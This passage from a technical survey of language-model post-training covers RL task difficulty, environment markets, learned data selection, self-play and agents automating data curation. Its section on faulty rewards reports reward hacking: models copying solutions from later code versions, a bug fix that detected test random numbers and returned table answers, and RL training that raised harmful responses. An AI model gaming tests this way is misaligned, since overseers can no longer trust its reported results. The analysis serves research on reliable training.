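| 95% | 34% | 96% |

*DRIFT* defines medium difficulty as the range where at least 80% of groups are useful. With eight attempts, that means success rates between about 18% and 82%. More attempts widen the range, but they take a lot of computing power. Generating attempts for the larger Olmo 3 Think model already took about five times as much computing power as updating its weights, and for the smaller one about fourteen times as much.

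### Keeping tasks at the right difficulty

The simplest remedy is to filter the tasks before training. The Olmo 3 team had its smaller Think model attempt each task eight times, then removed the tasks the model solved more than five times. *Nemotron 3 Nano* removed only the tasks its model solved every time. The filter becomes outdated as the model improves, and a different model should have its own. The Olmo 3 team nevertheless reused the smaller model's filtered tasks for the larger one because it lacked the time and computing power to repeat the process.

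Dynamic sampling deals with the problem during training. A program discards groups with identical rewards and replaces them with groups from other tasks. Kojic and colleagues generated about 1.5 times as many groups as they needed, while Olmo 3's program kept drawing tasks until the batch was full. Ettinger and colleagues found that replacing the discarded groups made training much more stable, because without replacements the number of useful attempts per batch shrank over time.

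*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of tasks on which every attempt failed and the model's relative performance. This doesn't prove that the failed tasks lowered the model's performance, since a weaker model would fail more tasks anyway.

An experiment in *PivotRL* (2026) is more informative because it removed parts of the recipe one at a time. The method trains a model on single steps from recorded tool-use sessions. It selects steps where the model's attempts have mixed results and rewards any action that accomplishes the step.

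| Training | Tool-use score |
|---|---|
| None | 44.35 |
| Imitating the recorded sessions | 58.44 |
| Reinforcement learning with filter and flexible reward | 63.81 |
| Without the filter | 59.68 |
| Without the filter, and with a strict reward | 57.34 |

Without the filter and the flexible reward, reinforcement learning did slightly worse than imitation of the same data, so whether it was worth using depended on how engineers selected the steps and wrote the reward.

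Developers may also schedule tasks from easy to hard. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, a program sampled tasks around a target success rate that fell steadily during training, and kept each subject's share fixed. When progress stalled, the engineers measured the success rate on every task again, using the best model so far, and built a new schedule. In their comparison, random sampling favoured easier tasks, and the model did not learn the harder ones well.

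*When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) tested schedules on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The experiment used four seeds, each of which sets the random choices in a run.

| Method | Correct answers for each seed | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No schedule | 43.2%, 47.0%, 7.7%, 7.7% | 26.4% |
| Fixed schedule | 44.5%, 41.9%, 19.2%, 34.3% | 35.0% |
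| Schedule that adapts to results | 45.8%, 58.9%, 25.1%, 39.9% | 42.4% |

The fixed schedule's advantage comes almost entirely from the two seeds on which training without a schedule went badly. On the other two seeds, the fixed schedule made little difference or did slightly worse. The adaptive schedule beat the fixed one on all four seeds, but four runs with such varied results are too few to show how large the gain is.

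Chance can determine whether training works. In *NeutronGym* (2026), researchers trained a language model to design parts of scientific instruments that use neutron beams. On one type of part, training raised the success rate from 2.0% to 55.0%. When they repeated the run and changed only the random seed, the success rate reached only 2.3%. About a quarter of the groups in the failed run produced a learning signal, compared with roughly half in the successful run.

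Some methods reduce the need for a hand-made schedule. *Max Out GRPO Signal* makes a hard problem easier by giving the model the beginning of a worked solution. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) uses a program to find the best success rate to aim for. The target settled at about 29% for groups of eight and 18% for groups of sixteen, and an easy-to-hard order emerged without anyone scheduling it.

### How companies make and buy environments

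Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, gathered information from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories. An environment provides the actions a model can take and the surroundings it acts on, such as a copy of a website or a folder of program code. Each task adds an instruction and a grader. In a copy of a spreadsheet program, the instruction might be to make a table of revenue by region, and the grader would compare the result with a reference solution. A spreadsheet environment like this can support hundreds of tasks, but coding environments often contain only one.

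| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000; rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

The website price comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which also reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of these copies. The other figures are rough because they come from Barber and Denain's interviews. An exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as one that lets the seller supply other laboratories.

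Specialised start-ups build many of the environments. Companies that used to sell human-labelled data now offer them too, and laboratories have their own teams to build them. According to The Information, Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025. Barber and Denain point out that laboratories still spend far more on computing, with OpenAI projected to spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

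People in the industry told Barber and Denain that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. Among other things, buyers have to make sure that contractors are not getting a language model to write the tasks. Several wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Once the success rate reaches about 70%, a laboratory might replace the task with a harder one.

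Developers already openly use models to generate much of the material. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes example answers that include 3.7 million mathematical solutions from versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 and 3.5 million solutions to programming problems from an open-weight OpenAI model. DeepSeek-V3.2 also acted as the agent in about 370,000 conversations that involved working at a command line.

People still helped with the difficult cases. NVIDIA worked with data vendors on questions that take 50 to 100 web searches to answer, though other models then did the searches. Engineers also wrote rules to remove bad examples of software repair, such as those where an agent changed the code but never ran a test, or kept undoing its own changes.

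Environments that track a changing situation can be much smaller. One office-work environment in *Nemotron 3 Nano* has five databases, 26 tools and 690 tasks. A program checks the model's work by comparing the final state of the databases with the correct one.

### When the reward is wrong

A model can earn a reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) calls it the common failure in reinforcement learning for agents and adds that outside reviewers often cannot inspect the reward function. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described models that found the solution to a programming task by looking at later versions of the same code.

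In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 873 bug fixes that had passed their tests and that developers had used as training examples for an open coding agent. When Rajan ran them alongside the correct fixes, 19.4% gave a different result on a case described in the bug report. Many of these differences were harmless, but a language model classified 6.9% of all the fixes as wrong. Two further reviews by language models were broadly consistent with this, though no person checked the verdicts. One of the fixes classified as wrong checked for the random numbers used in the test and returned answers from a table.

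The harm to training is less clear. Rajan cites a controlled experiment on short programming problems in which test quality changed scores on new problems by only 0.20 points. This is some evidence that a few bad tests do little damage, but short problems give a model fewer opportunities to cheat than large software projects do.

Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 programming tasks built in much the same way as many training tasks, and estimated that about 30% were broken. Some tests checked for details that the instructions didn't mention. Five software engineers reviewed each suspicious task and marked 249 as broken, compared with 200 in a review that relied mainly on AI agents. In an earlier audit, OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, but it had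 selected tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently, so the share in the whole benchmark is probably lower.

Repairing such tasks takes careful work. Rajan had a language model write additional tests to block wrong fixes, but 61.9% of them also failed on the correct fix. Training on those tests would have penalised the correct fix. Rajan's final procedure, which requires a known correct fix, keeps a test only if the correct fix passes and the wrong one fails. It produced such tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes. The maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro repaired or retired 480 tasks in 404 hours of engineers' time, or about 50 minutes each. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the repaired version, and a single round of attacks found 23 that still accepted a fix that behaved differently from the correct one.

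Sometimes the reward measures the right thing but leaves something out. During an early run of the direct-answer version of Mellum 2, the model began to reason aloud in its answers, often repeating words such as "wait". Kojic and colleagues compiled a list of such words and reduced the reward for correct answers that contained them. Near the end of training, the average mathematical answer contained 0.6 of these words, compared with 7.3 without the penalty. The *Nemotron 3 Nano* team similarly added a bonus for shorter responses, which cut their length by 30% without lowering accuracy.

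Other side effects remained in the finished model. After reinforcement learning, the direct-answer version of Mellum 2 gave harmful responses 23.1% of the time on one safety test, up from 8.4%. Kojic and colleagues attribute the increase to the known tendency of such training to weaken refusals, and they leave the fix to later versions. The six subject areas in their reinforcement-learning data did not include safety, which plausibly contributed.

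Mixing tasks can prevent some of these problems. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a model only to follow precise instructions, its instruction-following scores rose but its conversational answers got worse. Training on several subjects together avoided this, because the judge continued to reward good conversation. Runs were too long and expensive to test every combination, so the team first trained on datasets separately for 500 to 1,000 steps. It then combined the most promising ones for the smaller model and reused that mix for the larger one.

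### Learning from the model's own attempts

Learning at this stage is only partly externalised. The model learns from the results of its own attempts rather than from answers people have written, and those attempts change as it improves. Its successes and failures also affect which tasks remain in training. This can take a model well beyond what it learned by imitation. During the extended reinforcement learning that produced Olmo 3.1, the larger model's score on IFBench, a test of following unfamiliar instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1.

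But the model gains this experience only on tasks supplied from outside, and an outside verifier determines what counts as success. If all eight attempts at a task fail, the model cannot switch to an easier one. If a test accepts a wrong answer, training reinforces that answer until an engineer or another program corrects the test. Ettinger and colleagues also trained versions of Olmo 3 by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without the example answers or preference pairs, but these versions still needed a prepared set of tasks and verifiers. Methods in which models generate their own tasks are meant to remove part of this dependence.

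## Methods that learn the data selection, the tasks or the learning rule

Meta-learning means learning part of the learning process instead of designing it by hand. Researchers have used it to select training data and to find the rule that turns experience into weight changes. In related work, language models write their own practice tasks.

### A scorer that learns from its effect on training

Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, propose that developers specify the result they want from training and let a program find the data that will achieve it. Their program, developed at Google DeepMind, is a model with 50 million weights that gives each text a score. It learns from how training on a text changes another model's loss, whereas the quality classifiers behind DataComp-LM and FineWeb-Edu learned from examples or ratings of good text.

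Finding the best subset of a large dataset is computationally intractable, so the method gives every text in a batch a weight between 0 and 1. If φ_i is the score of text i, a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

w_i = exp(φ_i) / (exp(φ_1) + … + exp(φ_N))

Scores of 2, 0 and −2 give weights of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A language model, called the inner model, takes two training steps in which each text counts according to its weight. A program then measures the inner model's loss on held-out text and works backwards through both steps to calculate how small changes in the scores would have changed that loss. The program uses this derivative, called the meta-gradient, to adjust the scorer.

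For a single plain gradient step with learning rate η, the meta-gradient has a simple form. It uses the same alignment as the comparison of datasets with proxy models, a_i = v · g_i, where g_i is now the training gradient for a single text i and v is the held-out gradient after the step. Raising the score φ_i then changes the held-out loss at the rate

−η · w_i · (a_i − ā)

where ā is the weighted average of the alignments. Suppose the three texts above have alignments of 1, 3 and −1, so that ā is about 1.2. The scorer learns to rate the second text higher and the other two lower. The first text loses weight even though training on it would have helped, because the batch contained something better.

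With two steps and a modern optimiser, the calculation needs second derivatives and a lot of memory. Calian and colleagues ran eight inner models of 400 million weights each and averaged the updates they produced. They restarted these models from time to time so that the scorer would learn from models at different stages of training. Working back through four or eight steps gave similar results to working back through two. Even eight steps are a tiny part of a training run, so the method may undervalue texts that help only much later.

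### What the learned filter achieved

Calian and colleagues trained a separate scorer for each of three datasets and discarded the texts with the lowest scores. They chose what share to discard by trying five values on a model with 50 million weights. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for models with 1 billion weights on two of the five question-answering tests.

| Dataset | Share discarded | HellaSwag, all data | HellaSwag, filtered | PIQA, all data | PIQA, filtered |
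|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 75% | 41.5 | 46.2 | 68.1 | 69.7 |
| C4 before cleaning | 50% | 35.0 | 36.9 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| C4 | 10% | 50.3 | 50.8 | 72.5 | 72.6 |

On the less filtered datasets, models trained on the selected texts matched the final performance of the model trained on unfiltered data with up to 46.6% less computation. The scorer added little on C4, which had already been filtered with strict rules. Performance improved in 73 of 84 comparisons across all datasets, model sizes and tests.

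The 46.6% saving accounts for the computing used to score the texts but not to train the scorer, which took 58.4% of the computing used for one model with 1 billion weights. At the best rate of saving, a developer would recover that computing during the second run of that size, or sooner with a larger model if the savings persisted.

The table also compares the scorer with hand-written rules, since C4 is a version of the uncleaned dataset that such rules filtered more strictly. The model trained on C4 alone beat the model trained on the scorer's selection from the uncleaned text on all five question tests, including by 50.3 to 36.9 on HellaSwag. This doesn't show that rules are better in general, because the scorer's held-out text came from the same uncleaned dataset, so it was trained to select text that makes a model good at predicting uncleaned web pages. It learned to reject garbled characters,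 scanning errors and long tables of numbers, but nothing in its training specifically favoured text that helps with questions about everyday life.

When the team instead used human-selected conversations as the held-out text, the scorer strongly favoured forums, Quora and podcasts. The held-out text thus plays much the same role as a quality classifier's positive examples. Calian and colleagues warn that any bias in this text can carry over to the selection and become stronger.

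### Several scores, and scores for unseen data

Using a single score also means assuming that a text is equally valuable for every purpose. Sahi, Dohmann and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *SkillRater* on data that combine images and text. They trained one scorer for general visual understanding, one for reading text in images and one for science and mathematics. A program kept an example if any scorer ranked it above a cut-off, which rose over ten stages until 19% of the data remained.

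| Selection method | Average on new benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 44.68% |
| One DataRater score | 45.89% |
| One scorer trained on the pooled benchmarks | 47.01% |
| Three scorers, one for each skill | 48.40% |

All the selection methods used scorers with 150 million weights in total and the same schedule. The three scores were almost uncorrelated, so a single number loses information. But the better result required more human decisions, because the researchers chose the skills, three training benchmarks for each skill, and the schedule.

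Another weakness is that DataRater needs a new scorer for each dataset. Du, Li and Yang (2026) argue in *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* that the usual objective makes it hard for a scorer to transfer to unseen data. They analyse a related method, ScaleBiO, in which a text gains weight only if its value is above the current weighted average. As the best texts gain weight, the average rises, and texts that gained weight at first begin to lose it. Eventually, one text has nearly all the weight and the scorer no longer separates useful texts from harmful ones. Engineers can stop before that happens, but finding the right moment takes trial and error. The objective also encourages the scorer to rely on easily detected features that may not matter in another dataset.

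To fix this, they give each text a value that doesn't depend on the other texts. They train one model on the training data and a second on the same data plus the validation data. If a text has a loss of 3.0 under the first model and 2.4 under the second, its value is 0.6, and the scorer learns to predict that value. Du and colleagues report that such scorers carry over to new datasets, from a sample to a full corpus, and from smaller to larger models. Their experiments cover safety and instruction data for fine-tuning, so it's unclear whether the method would work for pretraining.

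### Tasks that the learner sets itself

A scorer can only choose among existing texts. A learner that creates its own tasks needs some measure of which ones are worth practising. In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a learner for progress, meaning a fall in its prediction error, rather than for the error itself. A learner watching random noise on a screen would keep making prediction errors, but it would get no reward because its predictions would never improve.

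Later researchers had programs design whole environments. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) describes a 2023 method called GROOVE that selects grid worlds by regret, the gap between an agent's performance and that of a reference algorithm. If the reference scores 0.9 in a maze and the agent 0.3, the regret is 0.6 and the maze is worth practising. In an impossible maze both score zero, so the regret is zero.

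Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, applied self-set tasks to language models. One model has two roles, proposing tasks and solving them, and reinforcement learning improves it in both. Each task involves a program, an input and an output. For example, a program might sort a list and drop the smallest number, turning the input 3, 1, 2 into the output 2, 3. There are three types of task:

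- In deduction, the solver gets the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it gets the program and the output and finds an input that works. Here 0, 3, 2 would also count as correct.
- In induction, it gets a description and some pairs of inputs and outputs, and writes a program that must also work on hidden pairs.

The proposer writes a program and an input, and the Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. A checker rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different results when run twice. The researchers supplied only one example to start the process, a program that returns its input unchanged.

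The model then attempts each task several times. If r is the share of correct attempts, the proposer's reward is

1 − r if 0 < r < 1, and 0 if r = 0 or r = 1

A task that the model solves once in eight attempts receives a reward of 0.875, and one that it solves seven times receives 0.125. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks that the model can occasionally solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe this as a preference for moderate difficulty.

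Training on these programming tasks also improved the models' mathematics. The table shows averages over standard coding and mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |

The 7-billion-weight model averaged 50.4, higher than the 48.6 of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems. The comparable model scored higher in mathematics alone, by 41.6 to 39.1. Training on curated problems also worked better for Llama, which then averaged 20.5. Self-set tasks can therefore work about as well as a curated collection, but the benefit depends heavily on the starting model. The "zero data" in the paper's title refers only to this final stage, since all the models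 had already been pretrained on data that other people had selected.

### Where self-made tasks stop helping

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, examined whether the Absolute Zero models had acquired new abilities. They measured how often at least one of k attempts at a problem was correct. The trained models did better than the originals when k was small and worse when k was large, though the second difference was not statistically significant.

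Such a pattern can arise when training increases the frequency of answers that the model already produced occasionally. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. Raising its success rate to 60% makes a big difference to a user who asks once, but hardly changes the result over 50 attempts. Chae and colleagues argue that self-play cannot go beyond answers that the original model could already produce. In practice, the limit is probably less absolute, because a language model gives almost any answer some small probability, and learning one skill can make the next one reachable. But training can't reinforce an answer that never comes up, and Chae and colleagues found no sign that the models had gone beyond this limit.

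The model's answers also became less varied during training, leaving it fewer new approaches to try. But the proposer did produce harder questions over time.

Chae and colleagues also changed the proposer's reward to peak at a 50% success rate, and final accuracy dropped by 2%. In *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, Mishra (2026) instead sets the peak at 75% for a method called Prism. The table compares the three formulas' rewards for difficulty.

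| Success rate | Absolute Zero | Peak at 50% | Prism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 in 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 6 in 8 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 in 8 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Prism gives no reward to a task that receives Absolute Zero's highest reward in this table. The model writes the tasks, but people decide what makes a task worth writing, and their criteria differ.

Difficulty isn't enough, because a proposer can earn high rewards by repeating one kind of suitably hard question. R-Zero, an earlier method, penalises questions that share wording within a batch. Mishra argues that this misses questions that differ in wording but require the same mathematics, and that it forgets earlier batches. Prism sorts questions into 128 groups by meaning and multiplies the difficulty reward by a bonus:

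1 + 5 · exp(−n/m)

In this formula, n is a running count of questions in the same group, and m is the average count across all groups. The bonus multiplies the reward by 6 for a group with no questions yet, by 2.8 for a group with an average count and by 1.2 for a group with three times the average. Prism scored higher than five other self-training methods on six of seven mathematics benchmarks, and it beat R-Zero by 3.98 points on AMC, a set of competition problems. But Mishra built the 128 groups from about 12,500 problems in the human-made MATH dataset, so Prism relied on topics that people had already covered to keep its curriculum from narrowing.

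Several other successors bring back outside material. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), R-Few uses labelled examples to guide the proposer, while SPICE bases its questions and reference answers on documents. Agent0 extends self-set tasks to tool use and treats the majority answer among the model's attempts as correct. This removes the need for an answer key, but if five of eight attempts give the same wrong answer, training will reinforce it.

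The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports research that found that systems collapse by default if they fail to control which data enter training or to tie their rewards to something real. Absolute Zero ties its rewards to the Python interpreter, which may be one reason it works as well as it does. Model size also matters. *Tool-R0* (2026) reports that self-play often stops improving smaller models within a few rounds, while larger ones improve more slowly but for longer. Similarly, in Absolute Zero, the 3-billion-weight model levelled off on tasks like those in its training, while the two larger Qwen models kept improving.

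### Learning the update rule

A model that writes its own tasks still learns from them by a rule that people designed. A learned optimiser replaces part of that rule, using a small network to turn gradients into weight changes. *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies learned optimisers to agents that learn from rewards. OPEN, a learned optimiser from 2024, also takes into account how far training has progressed and whether the agent's network is losing its ability to learn. Engineers still write the loss that produces the gradients.

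More ambitious methods learn what the agent should predict and how it should correct its predictions. In a hand-designed method such as DQN, the agent estimates the future reward of each action, and training moves that estimate towards a target. The target is the reward just received plus a discounted estimate for the next situation. If the reward is 1, the next estimate is 6 and the discount is 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4.

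*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) replaced the entire learning rule with a learned one. The new rule was trained only on toy environments, but it still achieved a non-trivial level of play on Atari video games.

Its successor, DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), works on a much larger scale. A meta-network takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and produces the targets for the agent's next update. The agent also outputs extra numbers with no assigned meaning, and the meta-network sets targets for these too. The learning rule starts out random. A program then runs many agents in different games, estimates how well they perform, and differentiates back through their updates to improve the rule, as DataRater does to improve its scorer. Some of the extra numbers came to predict large rewards or changes in the randomness of the agent's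 behaviour.

Oh and colleagues first trained a version of the rule called Disco57 on 57 Atari games and tested it on two other collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the training games to produce Disco103, and tested both versions on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which neither had been trained on. They report results that match or beat the best existing methods on a number of benchmarks, including with larger agents than those used for discovery. The rule improved as they added more games, more varied games and more experience. People had designed all of these games, so the search still relied on a lot of human work. Discovering Disco103 also took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores.

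### How well the discovered rule transfers

Other researchers have since tested Disco103 in settings very different from those in which it was discovered, with mixed results. Gaspard used it to train small agents that received short lists of numbers instead of images. The table shows each method's average score across five agents after 4 million steps. Higher scores are better, and GREMLIN is Gaspard's own learned rule.

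| Game | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 beat the much older DQN on only two of six games, and on Seaquest the lead was small compared with the variation between agents. These results don't contradict the published Atari tests, which used large image-based networks and up to 50 times as many steps. But the results do suggest that developers can't count on the rule to improve every small project.

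GREMLIN tests whether a learning rule can be trained without human-made games. Gaspard generated games from randomly weighted networks, which determined the result of each action and the reward, and trained a rule on sixteen of these games. The trained rule did better than its untrained version on all 26 evaluation games, but scored below DQN on the six that appear in the table. It came from a single discovery run that used far less computing than DiscoRL. Gaspard also designed the family of games and kept only those on which a version of DQN could learn something, so the selection depended on a human-made algorithm.

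Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, found that the ranking of methods depends on the task. Disco103 outscored DQN in a continuous ball-catching game (0.94 to 0.77 on a normalised score), but DQN outscored Disco103 in a tracking task (0.96 to 0.73). When Luo reversed the controls partway through training, Disco103 seemed to adapt much better, leading DQN by 0.516 on a measure of performance after the change. That lead came from a memory setting chosen by people, and Disco103 trailed by 0.090 once both methods stored the same amount of past experience.

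Disco103's weights never change after discovery, but part of its behaviour adjusts to the individual learner. Unlike a fixed formula, it carries an internal memory from one update to the next throughout an agent's life. In Luo's experiments with a simple game, Disco103 coped with rewards that varied in size by a factor of a million. When Luo erased the memory after every update, that range shrank to a factor of a thousand.

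Transfer is harder still when several agents learn together. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a hand-designed method for teams. In the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, agents trained with MAPPO scored 18.5 with their usual partners but 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, while agents trained with Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. In a short navigation experiment, however, the partner's learning hid a decline in the agent under study. The team's score under Disco103 rose by 1.07, but the agent did slightly worse than before when paired with its original, untrained partner.

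It's also unclear which way of searching for learning rules works best. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points to a severe lack of comparisons between methods. Language models can now search for rules written as code. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) takes this approach, keeping the agent's network and the optimiser fixed and varying only the rule.

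### What people still supply

DataRater, Absolute Zero and DiscoRL each automate a different choice, but all three need a goal, material to learn from and a way to check results.

| | DataRater | Absolute Zero | DiscoRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned choice | Which texts count most | Which tasks to practise | How to update the agent |
| Where the choice happens | In a separate scorer | In the model being trained | In a separate meta-network |
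| Outer objective | Low loss on held-out text | Tasks the model can solve, but not every time | High rewards for the agents |
| Material supplied | A dataset and a held-out sample | A pretrained model and three task types | A collection of games |
| Verifier | The next token in the held-out text | The Python interpreter | The scores in the games |

Absolute Zero is the only one of these methods in which the model being trained makes any of the choices. It chooses its own practice tasks, but they must involve short programs, and it can't change the reward formula.

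People also choose settings for the search, such as how many steps to differentiate through, how much text to discard and how strongly to reward variety. Another program could learn these settings or choose the held-out text, but someone would still have to supply that program's measure of success.

The need for a verifier also restricts what these methods can learn. Absolute Zero excludes programs with random results because their answers are hard to check, and DiscoRL learned from games that report a score. General conversation has no equivalent of the Python interpreter, so Olmo 3's developers had to use another language model as the judge.

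## AI agents that do the engineers' work

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line and web search, to work through many steps without a person directing each one. To do an engineer's experiments, it inspects the data, writes a selection rule or a training script, runs it, reads the score and revises the code. An agent can change anything it can express in code, whereas DataRater can only adjust the scores it gives data by following a gradient. In both cases, the outer loop runs without an engineer but still outside the model being trained.

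Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) published a log of one such run in *PostTrainBench*. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, had ten hours and one processor to teach Gemma-3-4B, a small base model from Google, to complete Python functions. At the start, Gemma solved none of 20 sample problems. The agent found a public dataset, wrote a filter to keep the test problems out of it, and began training on 203,178 examples. That run hit a time limit after almost six hours, 38% of the way through. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and completed a run. It then found the missing file that had stopped the evaluation, and Gemma scored 28.7%. A last run on 30,000 examples reached 37.3%. The agent's fees came to $4.62. The agent worked around every failure, but a rough estimate of the training time would have saved more than half of its ten hours.

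### Choosing training examples

Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, tested agents on data alone. Their benchmark, Curation-Bench, gives an agent 665,000 training examples that combine images with text and lets it choose at most 10,000. A program checks the choice for overlap with the test questions, trains LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, and returns its scores on eight benchmarks. The agent then tries again, usually for ten rounds. It can't change the model, the training settings or the tests. It looks for the selection rule π with the highest score

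S(π) = E(T(M, π(D)))

where D is the pool of examples, M the starting model, T the fixed training procedure and E the average over the benchmarks.

| Training data | Average score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 0% |
| 10,000 examples at random | 31.9 | 37% |
| 10,000 chosen by ARDS, a published method | 33.2 | 53% |
| 10,000 chosen by ICONS, a published method | 33.3 | 54% |
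| 10,000 chosen by LESS, a published method | 33.6 | 58% |
| 10,000 chosen by Codex with GPT-5.4 | 33.3 | 54% |
| 10,000 chosen by Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 33.7 | 59% |
| All 665,000 examples | 37.1 | 100% |

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and Claude Code is Anthropic's. Claude Code achieved 59% of the gain, (33.7 − 28.8)/(37.1 − 28.8), with 1.5% of the data.

The figures slightly overstate the agents' performance. A random selection recovers 37% of the gain, and each agent's result is the best of ten attempts, chosen and scored on the same benchmarks. A fairer comparison is with the best of ten random selections, which scored 32.5, or 1.2 points less than Claude Code. LESS, which estimates how much each example would influence the target tasks, used about as much computing for its selection as ten agent rounds. On this task, the best agent roughly equalled a good published method.

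The agents' main advantage is that nobody has to redesign them for a new task. Kang and colleagues also had Claude Code filter image-caption pairs for a model that matches pictures with text. The resulting model had an average score of 0.166 across 38 tests, compared with 0.147 using the best published filter and 0.134 using all the data. Two general-purpose selection methods, DSIR and D4, did no better on this task than using all the data.

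Agents could rewrite examples as well as select them. Claude Code reached 34.7 after 20 rounds using a rewriting model with 9 billion weights, but only 33.6 after 25 rounds using a different one with 4 billion. The result therefore depended heavily on a tool the researchers had chosen. In the selection task, average results were still improving at 50 rounds. Some of that improvement may come from fitting the selection to the eight benchmarks, because the agent reads their scores after every round.

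### Cheaper ways to judge a recipe

Each attempt in Curation-Bench takes a full fine-tuning run. A full test of pretraining data would take thousands of processor-hours, and experiments already account for most of the research computing at the companies that Denain and Wu studied. Three other systems therefore give the agent a signal that takes less computing to produce.

| System | What the agent writes | What scores each attempt |
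|---|---|---|
| AutoData | A program that selects web pages | Small models trained on the selection |
| DataEvolve | Instructions for cleaning text | A language model that rates 50 cleaned documents |
| MetaCurate | A filter for recordings of coding work | Agreement with a language model that compares recordings in pairs |

AutoData comes closest to real training. For each attempt, Meng and colleagues trained four models with 125 million weights, which took about ten minutes on four processors. Agents based on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 1,200 selection programs. The programs could select pages by length, variety of phrases, topic, format, and perplexity under a small reference model.

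The program that gave the lowest error on held-out text first picks a third of the documents at random. It fills the remaining places by repeatedly comparing three documents and keeping the one with the highest quality score after adding random noise. The random third and the noise preserve variety. Low perplexity raises a document's score more if its phrases are varied, because repetitive boilerplate is also easy to predict.

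The improvement was real but tiny, and it disappeared as the models grew. At 125 million weights, the program's error was 0.9475 bits per byte, compared with 0.9484 for a random sample. At 897 million weights, its error was slightly higher than the random sample's, at 0.7349 against 0.7346. A second program, which the agents had optimised for the CORE benchmark score, still did slightly better than the random sample on held-out text at that size, but not at 1.3 billion. Its CORE score at 1.3 billion was 27.3, compared with 26.1 for the random sample, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a separate comparison, an agent given eight features did slightly worse than one given only perplexity.

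DataEvolve searches for better data-cleaning instructions without training a model. It runs 30 rounds for each category of text. In each round, one language model lists the faults in 100 documents, a second writes cleaning instructions, a third applies them to 500 documents, and a fourth rates 50 of the results from 1 to 10 and lists the remaining faults. The best instructions so far become the starting point for the next round.

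Mi and colleagues tested these ratings by training a model on text cleaned with lower-rated instructions. It averaged 41.2 over 18 tests, compared with 40.2 for a model trained on raw text and 44.1 for one trained on text cleaned with the top-rated instructions. The top-rated instructions produced the better model, but a single comparison can't show how reliable the ratings are in general.

Four multiple-choice tests, two of them medical, account for about 3.5 of the 4.0 points that cleaning added to the average. On all four, the model trained on raw text scored only slightly above guessing. Mi and colleagues think cleaning helped the model retain facts, but part of the gain may come from learning to handle the multiple-choice format. Cleaning lowered the score on HellaSwag, the test of everyday scenes, from 65.3 to 62.2. They suspect it removed colloquial language, much as the schoolbook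 filter behind FineWeb-Edu made models worse at predicting tweets.

Adding short training runs to the search might not fix the problem, because Mi and colleagues saw differences between recipes that emerged only after hundreds of billions of tokens, and the recipes' rankings reversed during training.

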